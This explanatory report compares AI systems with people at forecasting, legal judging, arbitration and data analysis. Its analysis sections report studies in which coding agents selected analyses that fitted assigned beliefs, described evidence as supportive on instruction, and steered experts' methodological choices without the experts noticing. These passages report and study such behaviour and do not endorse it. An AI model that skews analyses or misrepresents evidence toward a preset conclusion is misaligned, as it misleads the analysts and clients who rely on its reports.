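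Individual results favour people more than team results do. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four did in the summer. One lucky run can change an individual ranking, so the team comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that Pros and bots are now about level.

In the spring Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. In the Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and about two thousand dollars on it.

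These results are compatible because the Pros are a selected group, whereas the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best in the world. The Cup's rules may also help machines, because points went to those whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest. A program can check the news on every question every day, which few people with jobs will do for a share of a $5,000 prize. Checking this often would be useful outside a tournament too, but it is different from having better insight into a given set of facts.

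### Picking ventures

The contests described so far let machines search for information. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested people and machines that had exactly the same facts. The study used 30 American technology ventures that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The ventures had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much each would raise.

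A language model wrote a summary of about 500 words for each venture, leaving out the venture's name and the amount raised so far. Each AI model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of ventures in both orders, and predicted which venture in each pair would raise more. The researchers ranked the ventures by how many comparisons they won.

They recruited 346 managers to make three comparisons each and pooled the answers into a single ranking. They also asked three investors to rank all 30 ventures on camera without technology. The investors were current students or recent graduates of a leading business school, with experience in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital.

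| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The rank correlation compares the predicted order with the actual one. With only 30 ventures, the managers and the weakest investor did no better than someone could by guessing.

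The best model's lead over the best investor is less secure. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and the comparison is between the best of about twenty models and the best of three people. However, several models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one model scoring well by chance. Most of these were versions of GPT-5 and tended to agree, so they are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent models would be. Claude models, which do well on most standard tests, ranked near the bottom of the models tested. The strongest models did well again in a second sample of 26 ventures, but no people took part.

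When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking of the ventures with the best model's, the forecast was less accurate than the model's alone, with the correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.67. They combined the rankings only after both were complete, so the study did not test how well an investor would forecast after discussing the ventures with a model.

The managers look much better when judged by how much money their top picks raised. The ventures raised between $10 and $481,926, so an investor who can back only five mainly needs to find the few big successes. The managers' top five raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50 per cent as much. The managers had mostly confused mediocre ventures with one another, which would have cost an investor little.

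The researchers think their results apply best to the first screening of many proposals from standard descriptions. Professional investors can also meet the founders, and how they run a company they buy partly determines what happens to it. Raising money for a few weeks is also a limited test of whether a business will succeed.

### What a forecast leaves undone

A human superforecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch produces a forecast for a few dollars in ten minutes. A government can therefore ask hundreds of questions where it used to ask one, but somebody still has to think of the ones that matter. For example, a neighbouring government may care less about whether a coalition will fall by June than about whether its successor would keep a gas contract. *Telling the Future* argues that people can rarely decide what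 to do from the probability of one outcome, because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it.

Many important questions also cover longer periods than a tournament does. The Cup covers four months, while a decision to build a power station depends on the next thirty years. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still have an advantage over such periods, but nobody has had competent AI forecasters for long enough to check. Fast-changing fields are hard for everyone to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, lists this among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI, though events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty.

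Someone choosing between policies needs a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens first, such as a recession if the government takes an emergency loan. According to the blog, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters. They were preparing a new test, so the evidence on current systems is thin.

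Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about what to do. Suppose 100 countries can take a loan, and half of them have weak economies. Most of the weak ones take it, and a few of the strong ones take it as a precaution.

| | Countries | Recessions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak economy, loan | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Weak economy, no loan | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Strong economy, loan | 10 | 1 | 10% |
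| Strong economy, no loan | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All countries with a loan | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| All countries without a loan | 50 | 15 | 30% |

A forecaster who knows only whether a country took the loan should predict recessions in 42 per cent of the countries that did and 30 per cent of those that did not. But if the weak countries are otherwise alike, and the strong ones are too, the loan reduces the risk of recession by 20 percentage points for a weak country and 10 for a strong one. A government deciding whether to borrow needs this causal estimate, which compares what would happen to the same country with and without the loan.

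One remedy is to make separate forecasts for weak and strong countries, and to divide the countries further by anything else that affects both whether they take the loan and whether they have a recession. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. The method still fails if an important factor is missing, such as a finance minister's private knowledge that a bank is about to collapse. It is also hard to check, because researchers can't observe the same country both with and without the loan. The Institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

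Tests based on real policies give some reason for caution. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) describes 40 cases in which published research had established a policy's effect. Language models could use causal knowledge when the policy had the expected effect, but they went wrong when the effect was counterintuitive. Governments most need good causal forecasts in the counterintuitive cases, because they would not have guessed the answer themselves.

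In the loan example, ministers would learn from a correct causal estimate that borrowing reduces the risk of recession by 15 percentage points on average. If the lender demands pension cuts in return, ministers still have to decide whether the lower risk is worth the cuts.

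## Deciding legal disputes

No later event shows whether a judge was right to rule that three days was reasonable notice, whereas a forecaster eventually finds out whether a government fell. An appeal court may disagree with the judge, but its ruling is only another decision on the same question, and the losing side may think both courts were wrong. The judge's task also differs from the one that pretrial risk scores help with, because the judge must decide how a general rule applies to what the parties have already done, not predict what they will do next.

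Researchers have given judges and language models the same invented case, changed a few facts and checked which changes altered the ruling, because there is no outcome label to show who was right.

### The war-crimes appeal

The first of these experiments involved only people. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 32 US federal judges to decide an appeal from an international tribunal in a war-crimes case. Each judge had 55 minutes and read briefs about a single point of law. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point. They also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the appeal.

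The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy, and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment had followed the same pattern. Posner and Saran tried rewording the instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

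Only about 16 human judges saw each version of the precedent, so the experiment would probably have missed the effect even if the precedent had changed the ruling of one judge in four. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, and a court has some freedom to depart from a weak precedent.

### Rules and standards

A later experiment distinguished between legal rules and standards. A rule, such as "give seven days' notice", fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as "give reasonable notice", leaves the judge to work that out afterwards. Rules are easier to predict, but they can be harsh in borderline cases. A tenant whose letter arrives an hour late loses, even if the landlord suffered no harm. A standard lets the judge excuse the tenant, but neither side can be sure before the hearing that the judge will do so.

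Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a case about a car accident. Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When everyone involved lives in the same state, this standard usually leads to that state's law.

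| Court | Accident in Kansas, home in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, home in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. They found no effect of sympathy this time, so the large effect in the war-crimes appeal may not be typical of judges. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), they add that the judges somewhat favoured plaintiffs, and that those applying the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway.

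Posner and Saran gave the same case to newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. The legal blog Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

A judge who picked between the two states at random would be right half the time, but so would a judge who always chose the state where the accident happened, because that answer is right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. The judges' score therefore doesn't show that they were guessing. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. This makes GPT-5's perfect score harder to interpret for the South Dakota cases, which involve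 a standard, than for the Wyoming cases, which involve a rule.

### A better judge or a worse one

Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more closely makes a model a better judge. One argument that it does is that two people who did the same thing should get the same ruling, whether or not the judge likes them. People also plan their affairs around the law, and Kieffaber (2025) argues that anyone who values predictability in law should accept an AI judge. And if a defendant's character sways the judges but never appears in their reasons, his lawyers can't contest its influence.

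The opposing view is that part of a judge's job is to depart from the letter of the law when it produces a bad result. Legislators can't foresee every case, so someone has to notice when a rule applies to a person it was never meant for. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influenced the judges who wrote them.

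The two experiments can't settle this, because a departure from the law may be wise, prejudiced or mistaken. Leniency towards a likeable war criminal is also a poor example of wisdom, and a case in which law and justice conflict would be a better test. Suppose a tenant must renew her lease by 1 June, spends the last week of May in a coma, and writes to the landlord on 3 June. Under the lease she has lost her home, but many people would think that unjust.

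*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash handle conflicts between law and justice with how laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, handle them. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced law against justice. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat more flexible, but they remained far more rigid than people.

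Whoever writes the instructions for such a model has largely decided the tenant's case before she files it. Officials who choose the cut-off for a bail recommendation have a similar influence. Newer models may balance the two better, although GPT-5 showed no sign of flexibility in the car accident case.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar advantage in criminal sentencing, where every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Goldberg's work on clinicians suggests that this consistency should improve decisions. If three judges give 2, 4 and 6 years for the same crime, a model that gives 4 matches their average. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the model's sentence is a year too long, and comparing it with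 the average can't reveal that.

### Where a rule's wording runs out

Even a clear rule leaves some cases open. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether the rule excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart called the plain cases the core of a rule and the uncertain ones its penumbra. He thought a judge deciding an uncertain case has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

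Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied that a rule's purpose matters even in its core, the cases its words clearly cover. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and some veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but people who wanted the ban for quiet and safety may not object to it.

Some judges have begun to treat language models' answers as evidence of what words ordinarily mean. In 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, although the outcome of the case did not depend on it.

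*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) checks how well models represent ordinary opinion, using data collected by a researcher named Choi. On a set of legal questions, the answers of three leading 2025 models were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer, while a typical individual's were 21 to 23 points away. By this measure, a judge learns about as much about ordinary opinion from consulting one model as from asking one ordinary person.

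The model's confidence is also hard to measure. In one of Choi's scenarios, one method implied that the answer would flip at least 28 per cent of the time, and another implied at most 3.5 per cent. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* rejects the broader hope that language models can make judging objective by supplying evidence of what legal texts mean. Even if a perfect survey of ordinary usage confirmed that Fuller's truck is a vehicle, the judge would still have to decide whether it may stay.

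### Three arguments against machine judges

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant explained why no rulebook could settle all such cases. To apply a rule, a person must see whether the case falls under it. If she uses a second rule for that, she must see whether the case falls under the second rule, and so on without end. At some point she has to apply a rule without another rule to guide her. Kant called the ability to do this judgement. If computers can only follow rules, it seems they can't judge.

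The weak premise is that computers can decide cases only by following rules for them. That was plausible for programs that experts wrote by hand, but a system trained on examples contains no written definition of a vehicle. The computer still follows the rules of arithmetic, but those cover how to add and multiply, not what belongs in a park, and the hardware carries them out without having to interpret them. Kant thought that people sharpen their judgement by practising on examples. His argument explains why handwritten rules were not enough, but it does not show that training on examples must fail too.

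In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written with learned systems in mind, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", his word for calculation, however powerful. He argues that judging means holding one's picture of a situation answerable to how things really are, and giving it up when it turns out to be false. This requires a commitment to the truth, which only someone with a stake in the world can have. In his view, current systems reckon but do not judge, because nothing matters to them.

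A person who only wants a correct ruling may not mind if whoever or whatever decides the case doesn't care about it. GPT-5 had no stake in the car accident, yet it chose the right law more often than judges who presumably cared about getting it right. Smith's argument bears on accuracy only where caring would change the ruling. Suppose a builder's invoice is dated two days before the parties signed the contract. A judge who cares whether the builder did the work will ask about the date, while a system that assumes the file is accurate won't. But engineers can train a model to look for contradictions, and a bored judge may overlook one. Researchers could test whether judges or models catch more of them, though not with experiments like Posner and Saran's, in which the facts in the file are true by design.

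Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought some decisions should stay with people however skilled machines became. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum considered it obscene even to ask. He argued that some decisions about people call for respect and understanding from someone who shares in human life. A computer does not share in it, so in his view giving it such a decision wrongs the person concerned, even if the ruling is correct.

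Evidence that machines are more accurate can't refute Weizenbaum's view, but acting on it can lead to more wrong decisions. If human judges would decide 90 of 100 small claims correctly and a machine would decide 95, insisting on human judges would mean five more people get the wrong result. Some claimants might prefer the machine, especially if they would otherwise wait two years or give up because they can't afford a lawyer. The view is much more convincing when a court is deciding whether to take a child from its parents than when it is deciding who pays for a broken fence.

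### Reasons from someone entitled to decide

Courts take money and sometimes liberty from people who still believe they are in the right. The usual view is that this power is legitimate only if the losing party gets reasons from someone entitled to decide. Reasons show the loser that the court considered her arguments, and they give an appeal court something to check. A judge is entitled to decide because she was appointed under the law, and an arbitrator, a private decision-maker, because the parties agreed to it. Being right is not enough, so a professor who understands a contract better than the judge still can't issue a ruling on it.

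Language models can write polished opinions that are hard to tell from a judge's. Posner objects that the reasons in them may not be what produced the model's decision. But the reasons given by the judges in the war-crimes appeal, which left out the defendant, may not have produced their decisions either. A clearer difference is that a judge signs her opinion and has to answer for it. In close cases, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Others can criticise a judge by name, and she may have to defend the same reasoning in the next case.

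*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related objection that supporters of using models to interpret legal texts have not yet explained what would make a model's output a legitimate interpretation, since any person or computer can put words on a page. Supporters could reply that a legislature can grant a model authority, as it does for new courts. That would entitle the model to rule, but somebody would still have to be accountable for its rulings.

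A less drastic option is for a language model to help write the opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control over the reasoning and responsibility for the result. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "simulated judgments" model. The judge has formal authority in any case, but whether she also has real authority depends on how closely she examines the draft.

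### The AI arbitrator

Machine learning is easier to try in arbitration than in court, because the parties can agree to its use. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private disputes, opened its AI arbitrator for use on 3 November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties must opt in. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* adds that it is available only for low-value claims without live witnesses or complex questions of fact or law.

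The Association developed the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The system therefore has many similar cases to draw on in these disputes, but it could also have learned any mistakes the arbitrators shared.

Suppose a plasterer claims $40,000 from a builder, who refuses to pay because the work was late. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describe what would happen next:

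1. Both sides upload their arguments and evidence. The system summarises them, and the parties correct any errors.
2. A human arbitrator reads the case summary with the parties' comments, and edits the system's list of key issues.
3. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
4. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

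The law firm Dechert notes in *Arbitration* (2026) that the human arbitrator is responsible for the award. But the plasterer and the builder never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft. If the plasterer loses, he will get reasons from an arbitrator entitled to decide, but he won't know whether she worked them out herself or approved the system's draft.

The Association says that a human arbitrator always decides the case, but how far that is true in practice depends on how much time she spends checking the draft award. Checking it thoroughly takes much of the reading and reasoning needed to write one, as Sánchez suggested about medical diagnoses, so the most careful arbitrators will save the least time. Courts overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, so a mistake she misses will probably stand.

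Few results have been published. The Association's website says that early results show cases finishing 20 to 25 per cent faster and costing at least 35 per cent less. These figures can't have come from live cases, because a leaflet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) gave them in October 2025, before the system opened. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, and no later award seems to be public. Part of the reason may be that both sides must agree to use the system, and a builder who owes money gains little from a faster decision. The Association's figures also cover only time and cost. It would be more useful to know how often arbitrators change the outcome proposed in the draft.

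In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced another use for the same technology, the Resolution Simulator. One party to a dispute submits its documents and receives a simulated decision before filing a claim. The decision isn't binding, so issuing it requires no authority, but it could still end the dispute before an arbitrator reads the case. For example, if the simulator awards the plasterer $10,000, he may accept an offer of $12,000.

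## Professional analysts working with an AI agent

Data analysis requires judgement, even though a numerical result can look less open to dispute than a court ruling. The analyst has to choose how to calculate the number. Often several methods are defensible and give different answers, and no later event shows which of them was right.

Analysts can now hand much of the calculating to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent writes and runs its own programs. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the calculations and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran a randomised trial to test this assumption.

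### Different answers from the same data

Suppose a farming cooperative pays advisers to visit its ten members. One farm grows 900 tonnes a year and the other nine grow 100 tonnes each. The advice raises the large farm's yield by 1 per cent and each small farm's by 6 per cent. The cooperative will keep the programme if it raises yields by at least 4 per cent on average.

| What counts equally | Calculation | Average increase | Decision |
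|---|---|---|---|
| Each farm | (1 × 1% + 9 × 6%) / 10 | 5.5% | Keep it |
| Each tonne | (900 × 1% + 900 × 6%) / 1,800 | 3.5% | End it |

Both figures are correct, but the first describes the average member and the second describes the whole harvest. The figure the cooperative needs depends on whether it exists to help its members equally or to sell as much grain as possible, which the data don't show.

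Real analysts also have to estimate the effect of the advice. They could compare yields on advised farms with those on the rest at the end of the programme, adjusting for recorded differences such as soil. Or they could use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's yields changed. If yields rose from 5.0 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare on the advised farms and from 4.5 to 4.8 on the others, the estimated effect is 0.2 tonnes per hectare. The end-of-programme comparison is misleading if the advised farmers were more skilled in ways nobody recorded, and difference-in-differences is misleading if their yields would have grown faster anyway. Analysts can't fully rule out either problem, because nobody can observe the same farms without the advice.

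Researchers have measured how much such choices matter by giving many teams the same dataset. Ciprian's *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results* describes a study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024) in which 164 research teams analysed the same financial data and reached substantially different results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes a more uncomfortable case, in which researchers analysed a shared dataset on immigration. Those who opposed immigration tended to conclude that it reduces public support for the welfare state, while those who favoured it tended to conclude the opposite. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who tries several reasonable methods may stop when a result seems plausible given her existing beliefs.

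Like human analysts, AI agents can disagree when given the same data. Ciprian reports that Gao and Xiao gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, identical data, hypotheses and instructions, and that the agents made different reasonable choices, so their results differed substantially. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned agents opposing beliefs on questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, and after trying several analyses, they tended to select one that fitted their assigned belief.

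### A coin flip behind the advice

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an Anthropic trial that tested whether analysts adopt an AI agent's preferences. Fifty professionals experienced in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) each worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend expanding the programme or ending it, and their analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options.

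A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to make the best case it could for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The options below come from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages come from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial.

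| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms to assess | The whole membership, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

On average, the analysts followed the agent 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence, their choices would have matched the agent's about 50 per cent of the time, even if most analysts preferred the same option, because a coin flip decided which option each agent favoured. If 80 per cent of them preferred yield per hectare, for example, about half of those would get an agent that agreed and half would get one that argued for the alternative. About 86 per cent of analysts chose an option when their agent favoured it, and about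 14 per cent chose it when their agent favoured the other. Herdagdelen and colleagues report this difference as a 72-point effect.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything. When the agent then favoured the other option, 60 per cent of them switched, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. This implies that few would have changed their minds without its arguments.

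### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation itself. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending the programme. In the main analysis, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary, adds that a simpler analysis met the threshold (p = 0.037), but both figures come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass.

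By that stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold to compare it with, so they had less room for argument. But the agent had already influenced how they calculated the estimate. In the cooperative with ten farms, an agent that persuades the analyst to count every farm equally doesn't need to argue for keeping the programme, because the resulting estimate of 5.5 per cent is already above the threshold.

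Herdagdelen and colleagues found signs of this indirect route. Among analysts who recommended either expanding or ending the programme, the agent's randomly chosen positions on the four earlier choices predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only 50 people, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the result makes the modest direct effect less reassuring, because an analyst can resist the agent's advice on what to recommend and still reach the recommendation that its earlier advice made likely.

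### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, most analysts accurately remembered which options they had chosen. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. In a survey afterwards, 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit.

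The 15 per cent is weak evidence that anyone was hiding something, because the analysts had to justify a method, and a good reason for using difference-in-differences is equally good whoever suggested it. But a client who reads the justification can't tell how the analyst arrived at the method. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence.

People underestimate other influences in the same way, and experience doesn't necessarily help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price swayed their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their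 professional judgement.

### Faster work and fewer errors

Another 11 analysts chose to do the same task without an agent. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts who used the agent. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50.

A client might reasonably accept some loss of independence if an agent cut serious errors from 55 to 6 per cent. But the trial can't show that the agent caused this drop, because the 11 analysts without one had selected themselves and had less experience on average. They might have made more errors even with an agent. A second coin flip, to decide who got an agent at all, would have shown whether the agent made the difference.

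The size of the agent's influence is also hard to generalise to ordinary work. The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences so they could measure the effect. An agent that set out the case for both options would presumably sway people less.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the three researchers work there, and the third belongs to its fellowship programme. The main result does little to promote Claude Code, and it is hard to dismiss because it rests on random assignment. The results on speed and errors are more favourable to the product but much less reliable. Outside researchers could test how well both sets of results hold up by repeating the trial with other companies' agents.

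### Whether following the agent is a mistake

The farm analysts did not show automation bias as the radiologists did, because both of their options were defensible. Herdagdelen and colleagues note that research on overreliance usually assumes there is a right answer, which makes it possible to judge how much reliance was appropriate. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. People also take advice from colleagues because they find the reasoning convincing and sound.

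That defence works for any single analyst, but less well for the group. Most analysts chose the measure their agent argued for, whether that was yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, so their choice depended on which argument they happened to hear. Each argument gave a good reason to consider a measure acceptable, but it can't have given a good reason to prefer that measure, because analysts who heard the opposite argument were equally persuaded.

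The choice matters because some of the options measure different things. Advisers who tell farmers to buy more fertiliser may raise the yield per hectare while lowering the yield per dollar. A cooperative that is short of land would care about yield per hectare, and one that is short of money about yield per dollar. An analyst who lets the agent choose the measure is therefore letting it decide the programme's goal, which is better settled by asking the cooperative.

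When nobody can justify one option over another, the analyst can at least find out whether the choice matters. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run them all quickly. If the effect is above the threshold in 15 of them, the cooperative can expand the programme with some confidence. If it is above the threshold in only eight, the recommendation depends on the choices, and the analyst should say so in the report. Turner similarly wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives before he puts his name on an analysis.

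According to Mediafax, Anthropic's researchers also suggest that the agent could present arguments for both options or ask for the expert's opinion before giving its own, and that organisations could specify which decisions people must make themselves. Asking first may not be enough, because 60 per cent of the analysts in the trial who had stated a contrary view still gave it up. Presenting arguments for both sides looks more promising, though the trial did not test it.

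A clear brief may also help, because it leaves the agent fewer choices. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines how the framing of a task influences an agent's choice of method. In one experiment, the agent had to estimate how an exposure affected the risk of a disease. It could go wrong by adjusting for medication that patients took after the exposure, which might hide any harm the exposure caused through the medication. In one version, the researchers told the agent that they wanted the total effect. In another, they also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. They conclude that such signals may reduce the influence of framing. However, the person giving the brief has to know what the right analysis is, and an inexperienced analyst lacks that knowledge.

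### One adviser for thousands of analysts

In the trial, the coin flips made different agents favour different options, but a widely used agent might favour the same option for everyone. Suppose 1,000 teams study the ten-farm cooperative. If half give each farm equal weight and half give each tonne equal weight, their average estimate is 4.5 per cent, and readers can see that the teams disagree. If an agent favours weighting farms equally and 90 per cent of teams follow it, the average becomes 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 5.3 per cent. The agreement among those 900 teams would look like independent confirmation, although they all followed the same agent.

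Averaging the teams' results would cancel some of the noise, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists, but not a preference that they all share.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Only 20 per cent used a coding agent regularly, though among economists it was 39 per cent. Of those who used one, 86 per cent used Anthropic's Claude Code and 31 per cent used OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered access to Claude, which may have attracted people who already liked it. The report also raises the concern that an AI's analytical choices could "stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society.

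The evidence so far does not show research converging on one method. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares agents with human teams who had analysed the same data. Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a substantially wider range. Both agents' estimates and conclusions were broadly in line with the human teams'. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents also disagreed with one another. But variation between runs can hide a shared preference. An agent that picks one option 70 times in 100 will produce varied results and still shift a whole field towards that option.

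Claude Code's written conclusions were easier to influence than its estimates. When researchers told it to select findings that supported a hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but it almost always described the evidence as supportive. A reader who checked only the estimates would have missed most of this bias.

Checking that each analysis is competent would not reveal a shared preference either, because both options in each of the farm trial's choices would have passed. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents analysed a well-known economics dataset, and two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5 per cent of the analyses methodologically sound. The researchers found no statistically clear sign that Claude had chosen methods because they gave striking results, though they caution that this does not prove Claude lacks that tendency.

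### Who makes the decisions in everyday use

Outside an experiment, people appear to keep more control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

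These figures are compatible with the farm trial, because a transcript shows who settled a question more clearly than who influenced the answer. If Claude recommends difference-in-differences and the analyst replies "fine, do that", the model reading the transcript might attribute the decision to her. Every analyst in the trial had formal authority over all four choices, but the coin flips revealed how often the agent had real authority. The usage study had no comparable way to measure this.

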